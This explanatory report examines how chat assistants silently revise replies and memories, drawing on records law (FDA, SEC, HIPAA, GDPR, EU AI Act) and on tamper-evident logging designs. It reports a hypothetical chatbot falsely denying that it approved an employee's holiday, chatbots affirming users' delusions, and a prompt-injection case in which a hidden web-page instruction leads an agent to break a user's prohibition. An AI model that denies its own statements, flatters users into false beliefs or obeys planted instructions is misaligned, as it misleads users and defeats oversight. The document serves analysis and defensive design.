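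Liao and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells an employee a holiday is approved and later denies having said so, "effectively 'gaslighting' the employee" about whether the conversation ever happened. They class this as manipulation, along with chatbots that echo users' biases or push them towards drastic decisions, and say that such behavior may be intentional or unintentional. They added an entry for it to the catalogue, "Interference with personal decision making", under the threat type that covers people who don't know what a system does with their data or can't intervene.

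The case is hypothetical, and Liao and colleagues don't report seeing it happen. Three threat-modeling researchers listed 127 threats for the chatbot, and two industry practitioners reviewed the list. People who know such systems therefore consider the denial a plausible failure, but the list doesn't show how often it occurs. Liao and colleagues put "gaslighting" in quotation marks and don't define it.

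Still, the example shows why a false denial can matter more at work. An employee who has booked flights could face discipline for taking unapproved leave, and her employer both runs the chatbot and judges the dispute. If her manager believes the chatbot, she has to defend her memory against someone with power over her job. That is closer to the situations Sweet describes than a disagreement with a consumer app is.

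A permanent log of the conversation would protect the employee from the denial by showing that the chatbot had approved her leave, but it could create another privacy threat. LINDDUN also treats it as a threat when people can't plausibly deny something they said, and Liao and colleagues warn that stored logs could expose employees who have asked sensitive questions. The same log might also show her employer that she had asked about sick leave for depression.

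### Trusting the assistant too much, trusting it less, and doubting oneself

People use "gaslighting" for several different changes in trust. The tenant might rely on the assistant when it is wrong, which is misplaced trust. She might discover the error and start checking its answers against the lease, which is justified distrust. Or she might lose trust in herself. Most of the accounts above are about only this last change.

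Misplaced trust has been measured best, both in the experiments with altered word lists and in the one where a chatbot confirmed false details of a robbery. Stanford researchers found a more extreme form in transcripts of 19 conversations with chatbots. The chatbots affirmed users' mistaken beliefs and offered comfort without criticism, which led to what the researchers call "delusional spirals". Nineteen conversations are too few to show how common this is. A chatbot that agrees with everything a person says is also likely to leave them too sure of their own judgment, which is the opposite of what gaslighting does.

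Researchers have measured justified distrust only indirectly, by showing that people accepted fewer false words after learning that someone had tampered with their list. Nobody has tested whether users of a real assistant become similarly cautious after discovering a silent change.

The evidence on self-trust is even weaker. The sticker study didn't test whether people who blamed themselves trusted their memories less afterwards. Two chatbot experiments gave conflicting results on whether a misleading conversation lowers confidence in accurate memories, and both covered only memories of material from the experiment itself. To find out whether a false denial does the kind of damage Bella suffers in the play, researchers would have to ask people about memories unrelated to the assistant, such as whether the tenant had paid last month's rent.

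## How records rules and the law treat corrections and deletions

If the tenant reports a false denial, the company can check her complaint only if it still has the original reply. For decades, drug makers, brokers and hospitals have had rules that let them correct a record but usually require them to keep the old entry. These rules mostly don't cover chat assistants. European privacy law does, and it also gives people a right to have information erased.

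### Four qualities of a record

ISO 15489 is the international standard for managing records. In ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the current edition of its first part, a record is information that an organization or person keeps as evidence and as an asset while meeting legal obligations or doing business. The standard expects such a record to have four qualities, which Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* explains roughly as follows:

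- Authenticity: the record is what it appears to be, and the person named as its author really wrote or sent it.
- Reliability: it gives a full and accurate account of what happened.
- Integrity: it is complete and unaltered, and any later addition is marked as one.
- Usability: people can find it, open it and understand it.

A transcript is reliable if it accurately records the conversation, even if the assistant's answers were wrong. For example, if the assistant answered 60 days when the lease requires 30, a reliable transcript shows the answer as 60 days.

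| | Transcript | Memory summary | Compaction summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Usually good, since it shows who wrote each message | Doubtful, since it may not show who supplied a fact | Good if labelled as a summary, poor if it stands in for the original chat |
| Reliability | Good for the branch on the screen | Uncertain, since a background process writes it later and may guess | Poor for small details and standing instructions |
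| Integrity | Good until a reply disappears without a mark | Poor, since the service keeps rewriting it | Poor as a record of the chat, since it omits most of it |
| Usability | Good if the user can open every version | Fairly good, since the user can read and correct it | Good at Dartmouth, nil where OpenAI encrypts it |

The transcript does best, but regenerating a reply can weaken its authenticity, because a reply written in June can appear under the tenant's question from March. Unless the product shows when each reply was written, the June reply appears to be what she read in March.

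When ChatGPT's version arrows disappeared, the old replies were still on the company's servers, so the record had lost its usability but not its integrity. The US National Archives' strict rules for federal agencies, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records Management* (2009), follow the 2001 edition of ISO 15489 and don't let an agency use backups as its recordkeeping system. By that standard, a reply stored only where the user can't reach it has little value as a record.

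Integrity has a weaker meaning in computer security. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security and Privacy* (2021), which covers health data, defines it as the absence of unauthorized alteration or destruction. A service could rewrite the memories it stores about users every night and still meet this definition, because it has authorized its own software to make the changes. Ohio State's definition is more useful here because it says even authorized additions should be visible.

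The two summaries fail a test meant for records, but that is an unfair standard for working notes. Such notes do little harm if the original survives and the assistant consults it before making claims about the past.

### Drug records: the old entry stays readable

Suppose a technician at a drug company types 60 milligrams when the scale showed 30. She may correct the entry, but the 60 must remain readable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called Part 11, states, "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The software must also log the date and time of every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, so the log doesn't depend on the technician's honesty.

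Part 11 is a regulation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. It binds companies that keep electronic records under the FDA's other rules, and sets out when the agency will trust those records as much as paper. Earlier entries need protection because, unlike a number crossed out in a notebook, which is still legible, a database entry can be overwritten without a trace.

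Under Part 11, a company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it describes, a period set by other FDA rules. Drug manufacturers, for example, generally have to keep a batch's production records until a year after the batch's expiry date.

The FDA's rule for laboratory studies requires people to record why they changed data, according to FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*, but the paragraph on audit trails in Part 11 does not. FDAnews also reports that the agency's leniency about much of Part 11 doesn't extend to audit trails.

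Recording the reason for a change would be particularly useful for stored memories. If ChatGPT changed "You're going to Singapore" to "You went to Singapore", the reason in the log might be "user mentioned being back" or "date has passed". The user could then tell whether the change was based on evidence or a guess.

### Brokers' records: the firm can re-create the original

Brokers and dealers in the United States must keep copies of the business communications they send for at least three years and their core account ledgers for at least six. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. The Code of Federal Regulations sets these periods in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (Rule 17a-4), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces.

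A firm that stores these records electronically has two options:

1. It can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase.
2. It can use ordinary storage with a complete audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, which individual was responsible. It must also contain enough information to re-create the original.

The SEC explains that the audit-trail option lets many firms use their existing everyday business systems. The option allows corrections, but a bare entry such as "reply updated on 3 May" would not be enough, because nobody could recover the original reply from it.

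If a broker used an AI assistant to answer clients, its replies would probably count as communications the broker had sent. Suppose the assistant told a client that she had 60 days to reverse a transfer, and the firm later changed the reply to 30 days. SEC Rule 17a-4 would still require the firm to keep the original reply for three years and be able to produce it for the SEC and other regulators. The rule gives the client no right to see the original, so she might need a complaint or a lawsuit to get it.

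The words "where applicable" will matter more as software makes more of the changes. When a background process rewrites an entry, there may be no individual to name. A useful log would then have to identify the process, the version of the model it used, and any person who triggered the change.

### Patients' records: the correction is attached

The drug and broker rules mainly serve inspectors. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives patients a role in correcting their records. It applies to health plans, the clearinghouses that process health data, and providers that send certain health information electronically. Parts of it also apply to companies that work for them. Typing symptoms into an ordinary chatbot doesn't give the user HIPAA rights.

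Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), a patient can ask for an amendment for as long as the organization keeps the information. The organization has 60 days to act, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it agrees, it must:

1. identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it;
2. tell the patient, and ask whom else it should inform;
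3. make reasonable efforts, with the patient's agreement, to reach people who have the old information and might rely on it to her detriment.

If the organization refuses, it must explain why in writing. The patient can file a statement of disagreement, and the organization can write a rebuttal. Both stay linked to the disputed entry, and anyone who later receives that entry also gets them or an accurate summary.

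The third step has a counterpart in an assistant, because a wrong notice period can spread from the chat to the memory store, a draft letter and the link the tenant sent her sister.

An earlier draft of the HIPAA privacy rule used the phrase "amendment and correction". Many people objected that "correction" implied deletion, which could deprive later doctors of the original information and remove something a court might need. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the rule, dropped the word in response, according to its commentary reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

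HHS allows deletion in some cases. If someone else's X-ray is in a patient's file, a hospital may attach a note about the mistake or, where other law allows, replace the X-ray with the right one. HHS also rejected a suggestion that every amendment carry a date, calling it an unnecessary burden. The old entry is therefore less protected under HIPAA than under Part 11. HHS's *Am I required to keep the decedent's information for 50 years* confirms that HIPAA doesn't set a retention period for medical records either, so how long they must be kept depends on state or other law.

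| | Drug records | Brokers' records | Patients' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies keeping electronic records that the FDA requires | Brokers and dealers | Health plans, clearinghouses and most providers |
| How long | As long as other FDA rules require, with the audit trail at least as long | Three or six years for most records | As long as state or other law requires |
| What happens to the old entry | It stays readable | The firm can re-create it, or never overwrites it | It usually stays, with the amendment attached |
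| Who learns of a change | FDA inspectors, on request | Regulators, on request | The patient, and people likely to rely on the old entry |

No column fully fits the tenant's case. Under the broker's rule, her 60 would be preserved but shown to someone else. Under the patient's rule, she would be kept informed only about an amendment she had requested. That rule has no procedure for telling a patient that the hospital has revised its own notes unprompted, which is the closest match to a silent revision.

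### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has three articles on logs for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit assessment. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other laws, including data protection law, can change the six-month minimum.

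None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already fall under EU safety law. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products.

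An assistant doesn't become high-risk because someone asks it about a lease, but an AI system that a bank uses to assess someone's credit normally is high-risk. The workplace chatbot that denied approving a holiday is harder to classify. It probably isn't high-risk if it only answers questions about leave, but a system meant to evaluate employees or decide on promotions is.

Even where they apply, Articles 12, 19 and 26 may not preserve an old reply. They require a log of events, but Article 12 specifies the minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems. A log could show that a session took place and an error occurred without including the text of any answer. The three articles also give the user no right to read the log, so they would help an investigator more than the tenant.

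### Accuracy, access and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to assistants that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Four of its provisions matter most here:

- Accuracy (Article 5): personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data, considering what the data are for.
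- Access (Article 15): people can get a copy of the data a company holds about them.
- Rectification (Article 16): they can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement.
- Erasure (Article 17): they can have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs them. There are exceptions, including for legal obligations and legal claims.

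A company normally has a month to answer a request and can take up to two more if the request is complex.

The false memory of a trip to Singapore is a simple case because it is a wrong statement about the user, and she can have it corrected. The accuracy principle also gives companies a legitimate reason to update memories automatically, since a memory of a planned trip is out of date once the trip is over. But it doesn't require them to keep each memory's earlier versions.

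It is harder to say whether an old reply in a transcript is inaccurate, such as when the assistant told the tenant 60 but her lease requires 30. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script. It held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew, so he can't use the right of rectification to correct his wrong answers afterwards.

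A court might see an old chat the same way. If the transcript's purpose is to show what the assistant told her, the 60 is accurate and should stay. A note beside it could give the correct figure, much as a hospital attaches an amendment. If its purpose is to give her current advice, the argument for replacing the 60 is stronger. Users treat chats both as records and as current advice, so adding a note seems safer than overwriting.

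The right of access covers only data the company still has. If the company has overwritten the 60, the tenant can't recover it through an access request. If the 60 is on a branch that the interface no longer shows, and it relates to her, she has a good argument that the copy the company gives her should include it. The format of that copy also matters, because a readable file can leave out hidden branches, as the one in the ChatGPT export did.

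These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Whether a company has to tell the user

None of the provisions above expressly requires a company to tell a user that it has rewritten a memory or replaced a reply on its own initiative. HIPAA's duty to tell patients about amendments they requested comes closest.

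The GDPR addresses silent changes less directly. Companies must process personal data fairly and transparently, and a regulator could argue that secretly altering stored facts about someone is neither. Article 19 also requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell others who received the data, where feasible. The GDPR has no equally explicit rule requiring the company to tell the person concerned about a correction they didn't request, though it would be odd if the company had to tell a business partner but not that person.

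Article 50 of the AI Act covers transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system and disclosing deepfakes. The Commission has drafted guidelines on the article, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A user who knows that she is talking to an AI system may still not know that one of its earlier answers has been changed.

EU consumer law may cover changes to the product itself. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company must clearly inform consumers when it changes an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it as agreed. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the consumer, the company must give notice in advance, and the consumer can usually cancel. These rules might apply to deliberately removing ChatGPT's version arrows, but probably not to rewriting a saved memory of one user's trip, because the service is designed to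 do that.

National laws and the rules of particular professions may go further. For an ordinary consumer chat, though, anyone claiming that users must be told about a revision currently has to argue from general principles, and a user who was given the wrong notice period is unlikely to hire a lawyer to do that.

### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all "output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by CyberInsider. This included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete. The order was part of a lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, accusing OpenAI of training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission or payment.

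The news organizations argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to access paywalled articles, and that OpenAI's routine deletions might already have destroyed evidence. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of this evidence. The suspicion is reasonable because someone who had used a chatbot to copy articles would have a motive to delete the conversation.

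The order applied to users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, called the order "very worrying" and noted that it covered temporary chats, which users had chosen because they were supposed to disappear.

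OpenAI objected that "all output data" was far too broad and that indefinite retention broke its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. It asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The objection was sound, because people had relied on a stated rule when they deleted those chats, and most of the chats had nothing to do with newspapers. But the privacy argument also served OpenAI's interest, as a defendant, in keeping evidence from its opponents.

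Preserving a random sample of deleted chats would have been enough to answer the judge's question, with far less intrusion. If 1% of deleted chats contained copied articles, a random sample of 100,000 would estimate that share with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 100,000), or about 0.03 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to compare deleted chats with the rest. But a sample would not have preserved every instance of copying, and the newspapers may have wanted them all for their claim.

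The two sides reached an agreement, and the judge approved it on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats had ended on 26 September. It kept the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and it still had to preserve the output of certain accounts. In an update on 22 October, OpenAI described the remaining data as a limited set from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and OpenAI had not given it to the newspapers.

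For several months, deleting a chat removed it from the user's view but not from OpenAI's storage. ISO 15489 defines destruction as elimination beyond any possible reconstruction, so these chats had not been destroyed. Users bore the privacy risk without any benefit. If the tenant had deleted her chat that June and later needed the notice period, she could not have retrieved it, even though a copy might have been in a locked archive that lawyers might eventually access.

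### Where a private chat differs from a company record

Rules on records exist because other people rely on what an organization writes down. A patient depends on the hospital's notes and an investor on the broker's ledger, and the hospital or broker might be tempted to alter those records after a mistake. A private chat is often more like a diary. The user wrote half of it, much of it is about her, and she may be the only person who will ever need it. The ISO 15489 definition of a record, which emphasizes legal obligations and business, fits such a chat badly.

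Keeping every version protects the tenant against silent revisions, but it can also hurt her. Suppose she first wrote that she was moving out because she was afraid of her partner, then thought better of it and edited the message. If he picks up her phone and opens the earlier version, he will see what she wrote. She has every reason to want the original wording deleted, even though an FDA inspector would want it preserved.

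The National Archives requires agencies' recordkeeping systems to identify and delete temporary records once they are eligible for disposal, and to suspend deletion during a legal hold. Each kind of record has a retention period set in advance and is protected from tampering in the meantime. This approach suits chats better than permanent storage does.

It also matters who removes the text. A user who deletes her own chat gives up evidence that was mainly hers, but a provider that overwrites its assistant's reply removes evidence of its own conduct, which is the situation the drug and broker rules were written for. A provider could therefore have a duty to keep an intact record of what its assistant told the tenant for as long as she keeps the chat, and still have to erase every version when she deletes it. Part 11 requires a company to keep the audit trail at least as long as the record,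 but the earlier versions of a private chat should last exactly as long as the chat, unless a legal hold or another legal duty requires the provider to keep them longer.

Some chats are also company records. When an employer's chatbot approves a holiday, payroll and the employee both rely on the answer, so neither should be able to erase it alone. If the employee asks the same chatbot about sick leave for depression, the employer may have to keep a record of any leave she takes, but it has much less reason to keep her question.

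## Change notices, version logs and audit trails for assistants

An assistant's provider could be open in three ways about the tenant's figure changing from 60 days to 30. With a change notice, she would learn of the change when it happened. A version log would let her read both figures later. An audit trail would let an outsider, such as a regulator investigating her complaint, check whether the company had tampered with the log.

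A system can have change notices, a version log or an audit trail without having the other two. Wikipedia keeps past versions of an article, with the editor and time of each change, but doesn't tell a casual reader that the page has changed since her last visit. A broker's audit trail preserves old replies for regulators, though the client may never see them. A notice that a memory has changed doesn't help a user much if she can't read the earlier version.

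### One change as a log entry

Suppose the assistant answered 60 on 2 March, a background process changed the stored memory to 30 on 14 March, and the tenant came back on 23 March. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | "Notice period: 60 days" |
| New text | "Notice period: 30 days" |
| Cause | Nightly update, citing the lease clause on returning the deposit |
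| Author | The memory process, with the version of the model it used; no person involved |
| Time of the change | 14 March, 02:10 |
| Old text true | From the start of the lease; no end date found |
| New text true | No start date found |

The last two fields distinguish changes that otherwise look identical. If the landlord had changed the terms, 60 would have been correct until, say, 31 March, and 30 from 1 April. If the assistant's first answer was wrong, 30 was correct all along. Here the process found no date for a change, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. A well-designed service would treat the missing date as a reason to ask her.

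*Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that comes close to this. Each stored fact includes when it holds, when the system recorded it and links to the messages it came from. A label shows whether it is the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. The software never rewrites a fact. If the user changes her mind, it marks the old fact as no longer valid and keeps it in the record. A nightly process writes a summary profile, which could contain errors, but this does not change the underlying facts.

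Other designs differ in how users get an old version back. *Cognis* (2026) saves every update as a new version linked to the one it replaces, so the assistant can follow the links to answer questions such as "What were all my previous jobs?" *ChronoMem* (2026) accepts undo requests in plain language, but it restores the whole memory to an earlier state. If the tenant used it to recover her 60 days, she would also lose whatever it had stored since 14 March. *Memorix* (2026), which manages memory for agents working on a project, lets the user decide whether to accept an update and keeps the earlier results for comparison. Asking users first is the most effective kind of notice, though few would want to approve every small change.

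*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of voice assistants, calls it "provenance loss" when a summary hides a statement's source, time or later correction. It adds that the difficult part is carrying a correction to decisions that relied on the old information. If the assistant had already drafted the tenant's letter using 30, correcting the memory would leave the letter wrong. The log entry should therefore also list where the service has used the figure.

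### Three entries in a hash chain

The company could alter a version log as easily as it altered the memory. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses a more general form of this problem, how to prove when someone wrote a digital document. It starts from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. Its digital equivalent uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

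In their scheme, a client sends only the fingerprint of a document, so the time-stamping service never sees the contents. The service returns a signed, numbered certificate that includes the time and details from the previous certificate. It then tells the client who made the next request. A forger back-dating a document would have to fit it between certificates that other clients already hold.

In a toy version of these links, the starting fingerprint is 1. To get each entry's fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the number of days in the entry, and keep the last three digits.

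| Entry | Days | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March: the assistant answers 60 days | 60 | 7 × 1 + 60 = 67 |
| 14 March: the memory process stores 30 days | 30 | 7 × 67 + 30 = 499 |
| 23 March: the assistant drafts a letter using 30 days | 30 | 7 × 499 + 30 = 3,523, so 523 |

Suppose someone at the company changes the first entry to 30, so that the assistant appears to have said 30 all along. Anyone who checks the chain gets 37 for that entry instead of 67. To hide this, the company has to recalculate that number and every number after it, giving 37, 289 and 053. The new chain is consistent, but if the tenant's phone saved the number 523 on 23 March, she can prove that the log has changed.

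The toy rule is easy to cheat. If the company also changed the third figure to 500, the chain would end in 523 again. With a real hash function, finding such a replacement would take more computing power than anyone has.

### What the chain can't show

A hash chain protects only the entries recorded in it. If the memory process never recorded its change on 14 March, the other two entries would still form a valid chain. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, excludes completeness from its goals. Rebuilding the memory from the log, as *ChronoMem* does, partly solves the problem, because a change missing from the log also disappears from the memory at the next rebuild. The company could still bypass this, but a bug would be less likely to cause a silent change.

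Someone can also easily remove entries from the end of a chained log. If they delete the third of three entries, the first two still pass verification, and without a separate record the log looks the same as one that only ever had two. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening AI-assisted genome design, keeps the latest fingerprint and the number of entries outside the log so that the verifier can compare the log with them.

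Haber and Stornetta identified a related weakness: a forger could prepare a fake chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. Their scheme makes this difficult because other clients hold the neighbouring certificates. No other clients hold neighbouring certificates for the log of one woman's chats, so somebody outside the company has to hold the log's latest fingerprint.

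Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, studied logs kept by an untrusted party. In their design, users immediately pass each new fingerprint to independent auditors, who can then demand proof that a particular entry remains and that today's log extends yesterday's instead of replacing it. An ordinary hash chain could need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million. Crosby and Wallach arranged the fingerprints in a tree, which cut this to about 3 kilobytes. Frequent checks are therefore practical, but the design still depends on having independent auditors to do them.

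### From a chain to an audit trail

A chat is harder to log than a list of transactions because users regenerate replies, edit messages and delete conversations. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a log designed for these changes. Each question and its answer form one link, and regenerating a reply starts a new branch instead of overwriting the old one. The software combines the fingerprints of all the branches into one fingerprint for the conversation, then combines the fingerprints of all the conversations into one for the account. The user's device and the company's server both sign the account's fingerprint, so neither can later deny having agreed to it.

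The user's devices also compare their signed account fingerprints. If the company showed the number 60 in a chat on the tenant's phone and 30 in the same chat on her laptop, the two signed versions would be evidence against the company.

This would add little storage or delay. In a prototype by Xing and colleagues, the security data added 0.9% to storage when each exchange contained about 21 kilobytes of text. In an account with 20 conversations, most updates took around 9 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds. The prototype ran on a local machine without network delays, so a real service would be slower, but people already wait seconds for a model to reply.

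Trust is a bigger obstacle than speed. If the company also writes the app that does the checking, the user has to trust that app, so independent software would offer better protection. VCT proves only what the assistant answered, so a wrong answer would still pass every check. It also covers only the conversation, while most of the silent changes that providers document affect the context or the memory store.

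*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a record that could fill this gap, with a chained entry for every time information passes from one part of the system to another, including at compaction and when the agent writes to memory. In one of its examples, an agent reads a long web page containing a hidden instruction. The page triggers compaction, which drops one of the user's conditions, and text from the page ends up in memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves that text and does something the user had prohibited. The transcript would show the condition at the start and the violation at the end, but only a record of the compaction would show where the condition disappeared.

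An investigator also needs to know what software was running at the time. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank customer who follows a chatbot's advice on a mortgage and later learns that the product was unsuitable. Their audit trail would show which version of the model was live, what instructions it had and who had approved it. To protect privacy, it can store fingerprints of messages instead of the text. If the customer had saved the reply, the bank could check her copy against the fingerprint without keeping the conversation itself.

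Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has shortened the log, but this is true only if the auditor got the latest fingerprint from a separate source. They are more cautious about blame, since a trail can show that the instructions changed before the bad advice, but people still have to work out whether the change caused it.

### Whether people act on notices

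Version logs and audit trails help only after someone suspects a problem. Change notices are meant to raise that suspicion, but the evidence on general warnings is discouraging. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, pop-up warnings made no reliable difference to how 669 writers treated the AI's text, even though those assigned a warning had to acknowledge it twice, once before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Some warnings described effects that writers disliked, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", while others described welcome effects or both kinds.

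The writers may have liked the AI's paragraphs, in which case keeping one was not a mistake. The tenant has no such reason to prefer 30. The warnings also described what AI tends to do but didn't point to any sentence in the paragraph. When researchers named the word they had added to a saved list, people accepted far fewer of the next additions. The two tasks are too different to compare cleanly, but together the results suggest that a notice should name the specific change.

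Messaging apps and social networks have long used change notices. In *Perceptions of Retrospective Edits, Changes, and Deletion on Social Media*, Yılmaz, Gasaway and colleagues (2021) tested thirteen platforms. Nine let people edit posts. Of those, Facebook showed the full edit history, four showed only a mark such as "edited", and four showed no sign of the edit.

Yılmaz and colleagues then interviewed 15 long-term users. The users wanted to be able to fix mistakes, but worried that others could use edits to deceive. They liked marks and edit histories, but felt that a mark could draw too much attention to a trivial change. They thought marking should depend on how much time had passed, how popular the post was and how far its meaning had changed. These opinions come from a small group and don't show how often people open edit histories.

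Some apps also limit how long users can edit a message. WhatsApp allows edits for 15 minutes, and Signal allows up to ten within 24 hours, according to *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026), a study of security in messaging. The other person usually gets no notification of an edit, so they depend largely on the time limit for protection against late changes. An assistant could adopt a similar rule that lets the service edit a reply for the first few minutes and requires it to add any later correction below the reply. The change on 14 March, 12 days after the answer, would then have appeared as a new line under the 60.

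A correction in the chat reaches only people who come back to it. News publishers have the same problem, since a reader who never returns to an article won't see the note at the bottom. The tenant does come back, but if she had already sent her letter, she would need an email or an alert.

Notices can also make people too suspicious. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) tested what happened when people could see how someone had edited a picture or video. They trusted composited items less, and rightly, because the ones in the study were deceptive. But adding a logo to a photo is also compositing, and according to the study, viewers might penalize honest publishers for it. If an assistant marked every corrected comma as "edited", users might also distrust replies whose meaning hadn't changed.

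### Visible but unnoticed

A change notice can fail even when it is on the screen. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) argues that to recover from an AI system's choice, people must first notice it and then have enough context to judge it. The paper mentions inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

Their main example is a search for how the chance of having fraternal twins changes with the mother's age. Google's AI answer listed rates of 5.1% to 6.9% for women over 35. The source page, one click away, showed that the figures came from women having fertility treatment and that the rate for younger women in treatment was higher still. A second automatic answer repeated the numbers from the same page, which made them look independently confirmed. The tenant could be misled in the same way if her memory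 summary and her draft letter both gave 30, since one might have been copied from the other.

In a second search, for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy, two answers differed tenfold. The contrast was so obvious that Glassman opened both sources and learned that the higher dose was for higher-risk pregnancies. Glassman and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and didn't run an experiment, but the second suggests how to word a notice. The tenant is looking for a number, so she could easily overlook a grey "Updated" below the reply, but "30 days (was 60)" puts the contrast where she is already looking.

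They also warn against relying on an AI system to point out its own mistakes, because it can be confidently wrong about those too. Comparing the old and new text with ordinary software is safer than asking a model whether it changed anything important.

Comparing the old and new text works well for a memory or a reply, but badly for compaction, where almost every sentence differs. Glassman and colleagues describe an alternative to summaries that keeps the whole document readable and makes the less important words fainter. In a compacted chat, the tenant could then see that "60 days" had faded while the surrounding sentences had not. Dartmouth's service already does something similar with whole messages. For standing instructions, a separate list that survives compaction would be simpler.

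### The costs of telling and keeping

Users would soon tire of frequent notices. Among the ChatGPT users who donated their data, those with any saved memories had about 32 each. If a background process revised each memory once a month, a user would get about one notice a day, mostly about minor matters such as a finished holiday. She might well dismiss an important notice, such as one about her lease, along with the rest.

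Old versions can also get in the way. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, built a chat in which users can have the whole history rewritten. In one task, people asked about Ireland's GDP in 2021, then realized they had meant Iceland in 2022. In an ordinary chat, corrections appear below the mistakes. In Barry and Hines's chat, a model rewrites both sides of the conversation as if the user had asked the right question from the start. In three sample conversations, on average, 71% of the text in the ordinary version was out of date.

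The 17 participants preferred the rewritten chats, and 15 said they would use the feature. Most of them worked in research or software. One of the five questions asked whether the conversation was free of outdated information, which almost guarantees a higher score for the rewritten chats. Several participants also complained that they had lost useful text or couldn't compare the versions. Barry and Hines suggest previews, undo and version histories, and accept that rewriting may be unsuitable where the law requires fixed records. A service could offer rewritten chats without losing the original text by giving the model only the current version and keeping the old one in a log for the user.

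Some people want old versions deleted. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions use memory, one participant said of a passing mood that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough." Another complained that the companion still thought they were guarded, no matter how openly they talked. *Reglos* lets users ask it to forget something, but it stores the request as a rule, and a rule such as "don't bring up the divorce" still records the divorce.

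The tenant can use a log to help prove what the assistant told her, but other people can also use it to help prove what she wrote. Xing and colleagues cite a 2025 criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent.

Logs can also grow too long to read. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to produce millions of records, so auditors will need tools to search them and flag anomalies. The tenant needs something simpler, perhaps a filter that shows only changes to numbers, dates and instructions.

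### Erasing the text and keeping the proof

A company can erase the text of an entry in a hash chain and keep its fingerprint, because only removing the fingerprint would break the links after it. Suppose the tenant asks the company to erase the first entry in the toy chain. The company deletes the answer and its figure but keeps 67, so anyone can still check that 7 × 67 + 30 gives 499. The log then proves that there was an entry before 14 March without showing what was in it.

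*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools an agent may use, clears the encrypted contents of old records, marks each row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain as a new event. VCT similarly replaces a deleted conversation's fingerprint with a deletion marker calculated from the old fingerprint and the time.

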